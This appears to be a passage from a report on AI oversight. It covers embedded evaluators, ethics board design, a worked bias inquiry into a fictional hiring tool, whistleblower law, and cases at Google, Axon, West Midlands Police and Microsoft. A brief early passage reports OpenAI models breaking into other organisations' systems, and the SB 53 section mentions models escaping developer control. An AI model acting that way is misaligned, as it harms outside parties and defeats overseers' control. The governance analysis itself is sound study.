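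Chiodo and Edwards also object to the redactions. Chiodo thinks a company has "already lost the game in terms of safety" if its first proposal reserves the right to hold things back. Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial, not technical. Amodei's ban on hiding unfavourable findings would be hard to enforce, because readers can't see what is under a redaction. For example, a company could redact a finding about a faulty data filter as proprietary because the filter's design is a trade secret. A regulator with the right to read the full report could check whether each redaction was justified.

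Keeping evaluators outside the company also has a serious drawback, because they would miss much of what employees know. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. An outsider who only tested the models couldn't have found those warnings, and one who could request documents would have had to know what to ask for. An evaluator working beside the safety team might have heard about them in conversation. Chiodo himself says that auditors mainly need access to people, so he can't want them to keep too great a distance.

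The main risks of embedding evaluators in a company seem manageable if the company doesn't control their careers. American bank regulators already station their own examiners inside the largest banks. An outside body could employ the AI evaluators, move them to another company every year or two, and bar them from taking a job at any company they had recently examined. A second team that doesn't socialize with the company's staff could then repeat a random fifth of their checks, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

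## How can an ethics board handle concerns and reports of bias?

An evaluator inside a company may hear about a faulty data filter informally, but most people who notice such faults are employees or customers, and they need somewhere to report them. An ethics board can take these reports, but it can do little with them unless it can see the company's records and someone is required to respond to its findings.

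*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes five choices a company has to make about its board: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources. The paper is mainly about preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, but a company that wants its board to deal with bias faces the same choices.

### Six possible responsibilities

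A board can have one or more of the responsibilities that Schuett and colleagues list. The last column is a judgement about what each would require in practice.

| Responsibility | What the board does | Does it need training records? |
|---|---|---|
| Advising the directors | Comments on research priorities, commercial plans, partnerships and investors | Rarely |
| Overseeing releases and publications | Sets a release policy and reviews particular models and papers | Yes, to check what the company trained and tested |
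| Supporting risk assessments | Points out missing risks, tries to get round safety filters, or commissions an outside audit | Yes, for faults that come from the data |
| Reviewing risk management | Checks the company's procedures against laws, standards and its own policies | Samples, to see whether staff follow the procedures |
| Interpreting ethics principles | Decides what a word such as "fair" means, in general or in one case | Only for particular cases |
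| Serving as a contact for whistleblowers | Receives reports, passes them to the directors and advises the people who made them | Yes, to find out whether a report is right |

Reviewing releases gives a board the most influence, because it can raise an objection before anyone gets hurt. But other teams may check a model less carefully if they expect the board to catch their mistakes. Schuett and colleagues think the whistleblower role is very promising but warn that a board could easily make things worse. Staff have to trust the board, and at least one member needs experience with whistleblower cases.

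### Members, votes and money

Most of the boards that Schuett and colleagues looked at have 10 to 20 members. The researchers recommend a mix of technical, ethical and legal expertise, and members from groups that AI systems have often harmed. The company shouldn't be able to remove members because it dislikes their decisions.

Members who meet a few times a year can comment on a summary, but tracing a fault through a training run takes days or weeks. A part-time board therefore needs staff, or the money to hire an outside expert. If the company pays for this directly, it can threaten to cut the budget. Meta reduces that risk by paying several years' funding in advance into a trust for its Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram.

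Rules about voting and meetings can also weaken a board. Suppose a board of ten can vote only when eight members are present. If three are on holiday, it can't decide anything, and a biased tool stays in use. If only the company can call meetings, the board also has to wait for the company in an emergency.

The board also needs a way to get information that managers haven't selected. Managers can delay a document or bury the important page in a very long one, so Schuett and colleagues advise boards to combine several sources, including conversations with employees they trust. (They add that whistleblowers' accounts may be too negative, just as managers' may be too positive.)

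### What can a board compel?

A board outside the company can also be purely advisory. The table compares an advisory board with two stronger arrangements.

| Type of board | What it can compel | How the company can ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Nothing, though it can complain to the directors | Go ahead anyway, or stop asking for advice |
| Internal, with a veto | A halt to a release, as long as the company respects its own rules | Override the veto, change the rules or dissolve the board |
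| Outside the company, with a contract that makes its decisions binding | Whatever the contract covers, which may include documents | Break the contract and pay damages, or keep awkward questions out of its scope |

Making an internal board's decisions legally binding is very difficult, if not impossible, according to Schuett and colleagues. Even an outside board can't force a company to obey, because the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. When they wrote, Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board that could make binding decisions, and those decisions concern posts rather than how Meta trains its models.

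An internal board can usually get information more easily because its members know whom to ask. An outside board is more independent but sees only public information and whatever the company shares. For handling reports of bias, a right to see documents is probably more useful than a veto, because a board with a veto but no records would have to either block a product on suspicion or let it through.

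Any board can also use publicity. It can publish its decision, if its rules allow that, or its members can resign. Employees may also threaten to leave, which matters a great deal to a company that struggles to hire engineers.

### An internal audit as a source of evidence

Board members seldom have time to collect technical evidence themselves. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a procedure that a company's own auditors can follow before a product's release. Most of the researchers worked at Google. One of their fictional examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles:

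1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the product is for and which principles apply to it. An ethics review board considers who might be harmed and puts its views in writing. For the booth, the main risk is that it won't work for some customers.
2. **Mapping.** The auditors list who built each part, interview them and begin a table of possible failures. The booth might fail for autistic people who smile differently, or for people from cultures where smiling in photos is unusual.
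3. **Artefact collection.** They use a checklist to gather the documents that should exist, including a datasheet and a model card. The datasheet for the booth's training photos shows that only about 22% of the people are over 46.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the product fail in the ways they listed, then rank each risk by how likely and how severe it is.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The company might add more varied photos to the training data and let customers take the picture themselves by default. The auditors put all the documents in one file, which they summarise in a report.

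The file is more useful to a board than the report alone because it lets someone reconstruct the main decisions later. With only the report, the board would have to trust the auditors' choice of what to include.

Documents are often missing at the third stage. Raji and colleagues suggest that the auditors either make the product team write the missing documents afterwards or write them themselves. This gives the board something to read, but the auditors should label them as reconstructions.

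The procedure also doesn't set a limit on how much unfairness is acceptable. If the booth detects 98% of younger customers' smiles and 91% of older customers', somebody has to decide whether that gap is too large. An ethics board could set the limit, preferably before anyone sees the results.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure only with invented clients, so their paper can't show how well it works in a real company. They acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and that other industries combine internal audits with outside checks. Schuett and colleagues think an ethics board that reviews risk management adds little if a company already has an internal audit department. But such a department may have no procedure for handling a support worker's concern that a product is unfair.

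### One report of bias

Suppose the vendor of the fictional hiring tool has an internal ethics board with a written right to see documents but no veto. On 3 October a support worker tells the board that recruiters at two client companies keep reversing the tool's rejections of people in their fifties.

The board member who takes the report writes down what the worker saw separately from what she suspects, confirms in writing that the board has received the report, and tells only one colleague the worker's name. Only four people handle the two clients involved, so if the board asked for just those clients' logs, the worker's manager could still easily guess who had complained. The board therefore asks for six months of logs from all twelve clients.

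It also asks for the lineage of model 1.4, the version in use. An engineer from another team extracts the files, so the people who built the tool don't choose what the board sees. She checks the training files against the hash the vendor published in May.

The logs contain 900 rejections that recruiters reversed. Of those applications, 38% had no graduation year, compared with 9% of all applications. Older applicants sometimes leave it out because it reveals their age. If the vendor hadn't logged the reversals, the board would have had only the worker's impression as evidence.

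The engineer then tests the tool on 400 applications that do include a graduation year. It passes 212 of them, but only 132 when she deletes the year and changes nothing else. The base model, which the vendor fine-tuned to make the tool, rates the applications about the same with and without the year, so she looks for the cause in the fine-tuning data.

Only 11 of the 48,000 applications in that data lack a graduation year, because the vendor's filter treated forms without one as incomplete and removed them. The model therefore trained on almost no such applications, which may explain the low scores.

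To test that explanation, the engineer would need the 12,000 applications that the filter removed, but the vendor recorded only how many there were. The inquiry into the cause stops here because the board can't find out how many of the missing applications came from older people, and the engineer can't put them back and retrain the model to see whether the penalty disappears. One of the three clients that supplied the data still has its original forms, so the vendor could restore part of the set.

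On 14 November the board sends management a written finding. It states that the tool penalises a missing graduation year, that this probably harms older applicants, and that the filter is a likely but unproven cause. It makes three recommendations:

- A recruiter should review every rejection of an application without a graduation year.
- The vendor should retrain the model with whatever forms it can restore.
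- It should keep a sample of everything that a filter removes.

The board's rules give management 30 days to accept or refuse each recommendation in writing, with a reason. For each one it accepts, management must also name a person responsible and set a deadline. On 12 December, management agrees to retrain the model by March and to keep the samples. It refuses the manual reviews because clients pay for automatic rejection. If the tool is still rejecting these applicants in February, the dated reply will show that management knew about the problem.

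The ethics board takes the refusal to the risk committee of the board of directors, which can overrule management. If the directors also refuse, the ethics board can't force anyone to act, but it can publish a summary if the company gave it that right when setting it up. The summary should include the fault, the missing record and management's refusal, but leave out details that could identify the support worker. The ethics board should tell her the result before it publishes, so that she can object to anything that might identify her.

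### Making money depend on a review

A company can ignore its ethics board more easily once it has built a product and promised it to clients. Stanford University reviews AI research earlier. In 2020 it set up the Ethics and Society Review, a panel of academics who consider how AI research might harm society. University boards that protect the subjects of experiments mostly don't consider harm to society. Researchers who win a grant from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) don't get the money until they have completed the review.

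Applicants write about a page on what could go wrong and how they will reduce the risk. At first, many argued only that the risks were unlikely, so the panel began requiring specific precautions. Two panellists from different fields read each proposal and either pass it with comments or ask for a reply. The panel can recommend that HAI refuse funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the panel's first year, in which it reviewed 41 proposals. The panel asked for replies from the applicants for all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. For 26 of the small projects, the panellists raised risks that the applicants hadn't mentioned.

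When the panel reviewed a large project on AI tutors, it worried that a system rewarded for retaining students might focus on those who were unlikely to drop out anyway and neglect poorer students. It also asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The researchers agreed to consult experts on educational equality throughout the project and to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present.

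The lead researchers of 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a specific change. One had reorganised the whole project around privacy. Six others expected the review to affect their work later.

These ratings probably make the review look somewhat better than it was. A third of the lead researchers didn't answer, some applicants had chosen the grant partly because of the review, and nobody had measured their attitudes beforehand. Bernstein and colleagues also ran the review they were evaluating. The specific changes are better evidence than the ratings, but there were few of them.

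By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals for over $67 million of research, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias was the most common risk and came up in 80% of projects.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could use another resource in the same way, such as permission to hire. The hiring tool's vendor, for example, could stop a team from adding staff until the team had answered the board's questions. But a review at this stage comes before there is a model to test or a training record to examine. It might have led the vendor to ask who leaves out a graduation year, but it couldn't have shown what the filter removed.

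### Legal protection in California

The support worker needs protection that doesn't depend on her employer's promises. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that an employer can't retaliate against an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes is a violation of the law. She can report it to a government agency, a manager above her or a colleague with authority to investigate.

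Age discrimination in hiring is illegal in California, so her report would probably qualify. The vendor should therefore give its ethics board formal authority to investigate. It is less clear that a report to a board of outsiders would count, because the law refers to colleagues.

SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, adds protection at companies that train the largest models. According to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), it protects employees who are responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents and have reasonable cause to believe that there is a serious danger. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also involve particular kinds of event, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its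 developer's control, so a biased hiring tool wouldn't qualify.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also let these employees report such dangers anonymously inside the company. They must send the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. An ethics board could use the same procedure for reports of bias, even though the law doesn't require it.

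If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. LawAI points out that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, and that nothing explicitly forbids a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. An employee who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause can properly use the internal channel, but she isn't protected from retaliation for doing so.

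### Protection in the European Union

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive protects contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, according to Koivula and Koch's guide for people considering a report. Organisations with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People can go straight to a public authority instead, but they can go to the press only in certain circumstances, such as when nobody has acted on an earlier report or the danger is imminent.

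The AI Office opened its own channel in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* has an inbox through which people can answer the office's questions without giving their names. The office undertakes to confirm receipt within seven working days and normally to report back within three months, according to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. People outside the EU can use the channel too, but AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) warns that they don't get the EU's protection against retaliation. (AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, advised the office on the channel's policies.)

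The Directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026, though Koivula and Koch expected that some countries might apply it late. The AI Office's channel is for general-purpose models and the systems the office supervises, so someone at a vendor of hiring tools would usually need to report to a national authority. The AI Act's duties for hiring tools don't apply until December 2027, but she could already report a breach of data protection law under the Directive's protection.

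The rejected clerk can't use the whistleblower channel, because she has no professional connection to the vendor. The AI Office also accepts complaints from the public about the systems it supervises, but the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires people to identify themselves.

Labelling contractors are better placed to notice bias than most employees, since they read the instructions and apply them thousands of times. The Directive protects them, but California's laws generally don't. The San Francisco Public Press reports that an expert panel had advised the state to protect contractors and third parties as well. Under the law as passed, a freelance labeller in California who objected to the hiring tool's rule on career gaps could lose her contract and have no claim under either whistleblower law.

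## Have ethics boards changed what organisations deploy?

The fictional vendor's ethics board got management to retrain the hiring tool but not to pay for manual reviews. Real boards have had mixed results too, though outsiders can rarely see what a board advised and what happened next. Four cases have enough of a public record to compare: an outside council at Google, an outside board at the police supplier Axon, a committee that advises an English police force, and an internal review at Microsoft.

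### Google's nine-day council

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders, including a philosopher, a privacy economist and a former US deputy secretary of state. Walker (2019), Google's head of global affairs, wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would consider hard questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. It was to meet four times that year, and Walker planned to publish a summary of its discussions. He didn't promise the council a vote on any product or access to internal documents.

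One member was Kay Coles James, president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation. Thousands of Google employees signed an open letter calling for her removal over her views on transgender people, gay people and immigrants, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. The privacy economist, Alessandro Acquisti, pulled out. Another member ran a drone company, which revived worries about military uses of Google's AI, as Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) reports. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google told Time and other outlets that it was "going back to the drawing board".

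The council had no time to review a product, so it changed nothing that Google deployed. Google's employees had more influence than the council. A year earlier, their protests had also led Google not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google might have kept the council if it had first asked staff about the members.

### Axon's drones

Axon, which makes Tasers, police body cameras and the software that stores their footage, set up an outside ethics board in 2018. The Axon AI Ethics Board's first report lists eleven members with backgrounds in AI, privacy, policing and civil liberties. MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data* reports that the board met twice a year and that, according to one member, it could not directly affect policy.

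Axon's AI ethics board saw products long before the public did. In 2019 it advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report* describes a feature of Axon Citizen for collecting evidence from social media and web pages. Board members worried about privacy, over-policing and faked videos, and Axon disconnected the feature from the product.

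Axon's ethics board spent more than a year studying the company's plan to mount Tasers on drones, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Axon proposed a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even this limited use. It knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so it also specified the controls that a responsible pilot would need.

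On 2 June, nine days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan. It wanted to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras with live video and AI surveillance. The board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings, and it had warned Axon for years against real-time surveillance. Members had pleaded with the company not to make the announcement, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Nine of them resigned. (One was Miles Brundage, later the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.)

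Axon halted its plan for a Taser drone as nine members of its ethics board resigned. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reports that Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, called it unfortunate that members had withdrawn before the company could address their technical questions. Barry Friedman, a law professor on the board, said Smith was "just jumping over the head of the board". The board's year of study and clear vote hadn't stopped Axon from announcing the plan. The resignations probably contributed to the halt, but there was also a public outcry, and nobody can separate the two effects.

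The board's successor is a council of community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics. It reviews "a limited number of early stage products per year", according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, so customers can't assume that it has reviewed a particular product. Covering Companies' *Axon trades Tasers for tech in software and AI push* (2025) describes criticism of Draft One, Axon's software for writing police reports with AI. The software doesn't store the AI's original version, so a defence lawyer often can't tell which words the officer changed, and an ethics board that understood audits would have objected to that.

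Even the board's best-known success didn't last. The old board had persuaded Axon to hold back from using face recognition on its body cameras, but that advice no longer bound the company once the board's members had left. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that look for the faces of about 7,000 people on a watch list.

### A police committee that publishes its minutes

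West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, has its own data lab, which builds tools such as models that predict reoffending. Since 2019 a committee of academics, lay members and police representatives has reviewed the lab's projects. The committee belongs to the office of the police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force. It has no budget of its own, and the chief constable makes the final decision on every tool.

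The committee can advise the force to approve a project, approve it with minor or major changes, or reject it. It can also ask for more information or advise on a tool already in use. The lab supplies briefing papers and answers questions, and the commissioner's office publishes most of the papers and minutes. Members usually learn a lot about a tool's data and accuracy but less about what officers will do with its results. In the minutes for July 2021, they complained that they couldn't judge a model's ethics without knowing how its results would be used.

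*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) examines the committee's influence. It draws on the committee's documents, a look at two of the lab's tools, and interviews with 26 people: ten committee members, six people from the police or the data lab, and ten community representatives.

Their clearest example of a blocked project is Most Serious Violence, a national model meant to predict whether a person would commit an offence with a gun or knife in the next two years. Its developers reported a figure of 54% on West Midlands data. The committee repeatedly told them this wasn't good enough to justify officers knocking on someone's door. The developers then found an error in the code, and the true figure was much lower. They shelved the project, and one of the police or lab staff interviewed said the committee's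 objections were part of the reason.

The developers, not the committee, found the coding error, and they might then have dropped the model anyway. But the committee had already resisted the model at its reported accuracy, so it was at least a safeguard against anyone deploying it before the error was found.

The committee also changed the data behind another model, which estimates how likely known offenders are to commit a serious crime. Members objected to the use of stop-and-search records. Police search some ethnic groups disproportionately often, so a person could look more dangerous because officers had searched him several times and found nothing. The lab removed the searches that had found nothing. A police or lab representative said the model was no less accurate afterwards.

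Technical details could still get past the members. An evaluation of the offender model for September 2021 to April 2022 gave these results:

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that were right | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | Share of future serious offenders that the model flagged | 0.75 |
| Specificity | Share of everyone else that it correctly left alone | 0.93 |
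| Precision | Share of flagged people who did commit a serious crime | 0.38 |

An accuracy of 92% sounds reassuring, but most of the people flagged didn't go on to commit a serious crime. Suppose the model scores 1,000 offenders, of whom 54 will do so. At these rates it correctly flags 41 of them and wrongly flags 66 others. Precision had fallen since the first tests, but the minutes of the meeting that received the evaluation in November 2022 record no comment on this. (The harm was probably limited, because the officers who manage offenders didn't use the predictions much.)

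The committee also has influence that its minutes don't record. One member of the lab's staff told the researchers about warning colleagues when a proposal, as worded, was unlikely to get past the committee. A police representative could remember many recommendations that had led to action and none that he or she had simply ignored. Another complained that finished tools were going unused because people were waiting for the committee's permission, which the rules don't require. An advisory committee can therefore come close to having a veto in practice if staff are reluctant to act without its approval.

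Some of this evidence may deserve less weight, because Marion Oswald, who led the study, has chaired the committee since it began, and most of the committee members interviewed had an interest in believing that their work mattered. The complaint about unused tools is more convincing because it came from someone who wanted the committee to have less influence.

Outsiders can't easily check the interviewees' accounts either. Oswald and colleagues found no public document that systematically records whether the police followed each recommendation. There was no fixed procedure for bringing a tool back to the committee once officers were using it. One member thought there was a "tiny chance" that projects were going ahead without the committee's knowledge. Senior officers could also be absent. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024)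 records the chair asking whether one would attend future meetings.

The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2020) describes a project that the lab itself abandoned as unreliable. The committee only commended that decision, so the outcome does not count as a success for the committee.

### Chatbots, stalkers and an invented football match

The committee is now called an ethics panel and covers more than data projects. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes the panel's work on a chatbot that answers calls to 101, the police number for non-emergencies. Members worried that callers would think they were talking to a person and that the bot wouldn't understand some callers. The police changed it to tell callers that it is a bot and to let them reach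 a human, and it then went into use.

The panel sent back an algorithm that estimates who will commit or suffer serious violence after a stalking case, because it might wrongly flag too many people and miss too many who should be flagged. The panel also advised the force to use video analysis only for serious crimes. This account comes from the panel's own report, which ends with a long list of organisations that have praised it, but anyone can check one change, the chatbot's announcement to callers, by dialling 101.

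The published papers are useful in their own right. When somebody filed a freedom of information request about AI projects, West Midlands Police replied that the panel's website already had the details and that four machine learning models were in use.

But the panel reviews the projects that the police bring to it, and an officer can open a general chatbot without starting a project. In January 2026 the force's chief constable admitted to Members of Parliament that Microsoft Copilot had invented a football match, which the police cited in a report that led to a ban on visiting fans from Israel. He retired within days. Reviewing new tools one by one would probably not have prevented the error. The force also needed rules on everyday chatbot use and a record of where each claim in the report came from.

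The British government plans to abolish police and crime commissioners in 2028, so the panel will survive only if another body takes it over.

### Microsoft's sensitive uses

Microsoft relies on a team of employees rather than a board of outsiders. Product teams must submit any AI system to it whose foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The fictional hiring tool would need review because it could affect applicants' life opportunities. Reviewers work with the product team and then issue requirements, which often go beyond the company's general rules.

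Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) gives the example of Smart Impression, which drafts the concluding section of a radiologist's report. The main danger was that a draft might add something that wasn't in the radiologist's findings, or leave out where in the body a problem was. The product team had practising radiologists check for such errors before each release. To meet the reviewers' requirements, it also left the feature off by default and required the radiologist to approve each draft before it could enter a patient's record.

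For the voice version of Copilot, the reviewers coordinated tests in which internal and outside teams tried to make the system misbehave. One risk was that it might imitate a real person, so the product team added a check that blocks any output that differs too much from the available voices.

These reviewers can see far more than Axon's board could, including unreleased systems and test results. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, they have handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. More than 450 of those came between July 2025 and June 2026, about nine a week. Over 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents or similar systems, and nearly 30% were products built for particular customers.

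The count is weak evidence of influence, because it would be the same if the reviewers had approved all 1,900 systems unchanged or blocked half of them. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports Microsoft's claim that it has declined to build and deploy some AI applications, but Microsoft doesn't give a number of refusals alongside its totals. Outsiders also can't tell how often an executive overruled the reviewers, or whether a product team kept to the requirements after release. Smart Impression shows what the process can do, but it may not be typical because Microsoft chose the example.

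Microsoft makes a stronger promise in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. It says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk in one of its most advanced models that it can't sufficiently reduce. An auditor could test that promise only by reading the risk assessments for models that Microsoft decided to release.

### The staff who do the work

Interviews with ethics staff help explain why a company may have a formal review process and still release the product unchanged. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people whose work involved getting technology companies to apply their ethical principles. These staff mostly lacked the authority to insist on anything, so they had to persuade product teams one at a time.

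Timing and incentives worked against ethics staff. Product teams worked towards launch dates, and anyone who raised a problem shortly before a launch became an obstacle. Managers judged teams by numbers such as user growth, but prevented harms were hard to count. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on. (Members of the West Midlands committee similarly complained that police officers often changed jobs just as they had learned enough to be helpful.) Raising a concern could also be risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

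Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. They found that companies commonly acted only after pressure from the press or regulators. Nobody was clearly responsible for fairness, so the work often fell to people who did it on top of their official jobs and got little credit for it in performance reviews.

Both samples are small, and people who agree to talk about ethics work may be more frustrated than their colleagues. The interviews also predate the current generation of AI agents. Still, the two studies found the same main obstacles, which suggest a fairly easy remedy. A company could make the review a condition of launch, as Microsoft does for sensitive uses, so that ethics staff no longer have to ask for attention.

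### Public relations or real influence?

Critics say that companies set up ethics boards to look responsible while doing what they would have done anyway. Google's council fits this criticism reasonably well, since it received publicity before it did any work. Axon's case is worse in one respect, because the company benefited from its board's reputation for four years and then bypassed the board on the decision that mattered most. Even a member of the West Midlands committee wondered whether the process was "tick-box compliance", though the member thought it probably did make a difference.

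The charge is too strong as a general rule. The chatbot identifies itself, the offender model no longer uses fruitless searches, and Axon disconnected its social media feature. Each organisation might have made these changes without advice. But in the West Midlands, police and lab staff credit the committee with some of them, and they had no obvious reason to credit it with changes they would have made anyway.

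In nearly all the cases where advice worked, the reviewers saw a particular product before release and could discuss its data or test results. General advice on principles has had much less visible effect. It also helped when the product's developers had to respond to the advice. The West Midlands lab returns to later meetings, and Microsoft's product teams have to meet written requirements.

Most of the successful changes were also easy to make. Removing the stop-and-search data didn't make the model less accurate, and a chatbot can announce itself in one sentence. The chief executive himself championed the Taser drone, and the board couldn't stop him even though it saw the plan early, studied it for a year and voted 8–4 against it. Boards seem good at improving products that an organisation is willing to change, but much less able to stop a plan that its leaders really want. To stop such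 a plan, a board would need a veto that managers can't easily override, or members whose resignation would hurt the organisation.

A board can also do harm while giving good advice. Axon's board listed controls for a drone trial it opposed, which risked helping the company present the trial as responsible. The board had a good reason to list them, because a careless trial would have been worse. A board in this position should publish its objection together with the controls. Axon's board was just starting on a public report when the company made its announcement.

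### Who has a board in 2026?

The large AI developers now have a variety of bodies, most of which are not ethics boards in the strict sense.

| Developer | Body | What it can do | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A council of senior executives and a committee of directors | Oversee the responsible AI programme | A yearly report with case totals and selected examples |
| Google DeepMind | An internal Responsibility and Safety Council, and another council for extreme risks | Recommend whether to go on developing or releasing a model | Reports on models, but not the councils' individual recommendations |
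| OpenAI | A Safety and Security Committee of directors, independent of management since 2024 | Delay the release of a model | A set of general recommendations from 2024 |
| OpenAI | An outside council of eight experts on well-being, set up in 2025 | Advise | The members' names and the topics they cover |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold a special class of shares | Elect some of the directors, and eventually a majority | The trust's structure and the trustees' names |
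| Meta | The Oversight Board | Make binding decisions about individual posts | Its decisions, and reports on whether Meta followed its wider recommendations |

OpenAI's committee has the most direct power over releases because it can delay a model as well as give advice, but outsiders need to know whether it has ever used that power, and on what evidence. Anthropic's trust has less direct power. It can change who sits on the board of directors, which may influence the company's whole strategy, but it doesn't review individual products.

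Google DeepMind's main council is responsible for upholding the company's AI principles, which the company can rewrite. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, so reviewers could no longer cite that pledge.

Meta's board publishes each of its recommendations and what became of it, a kind of record that is missing in the West Midlands. Oddly, the most complete record concerns social media posts rather than AI models. A developer could use the same format for its models and leave out trade secrets.

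The White House accord may add another layer of oversight, since its signatories aim to have an independent committee of directors meet by 31 January 2027. Of the five dated commitments that Stan lists, this is the only one worded as an aim. Such a committee would start with more authority than Axon's board ever had. But none of the listed commitments requires the companies to publish what their committees saw or decided, so the public may learn only that the committees met.
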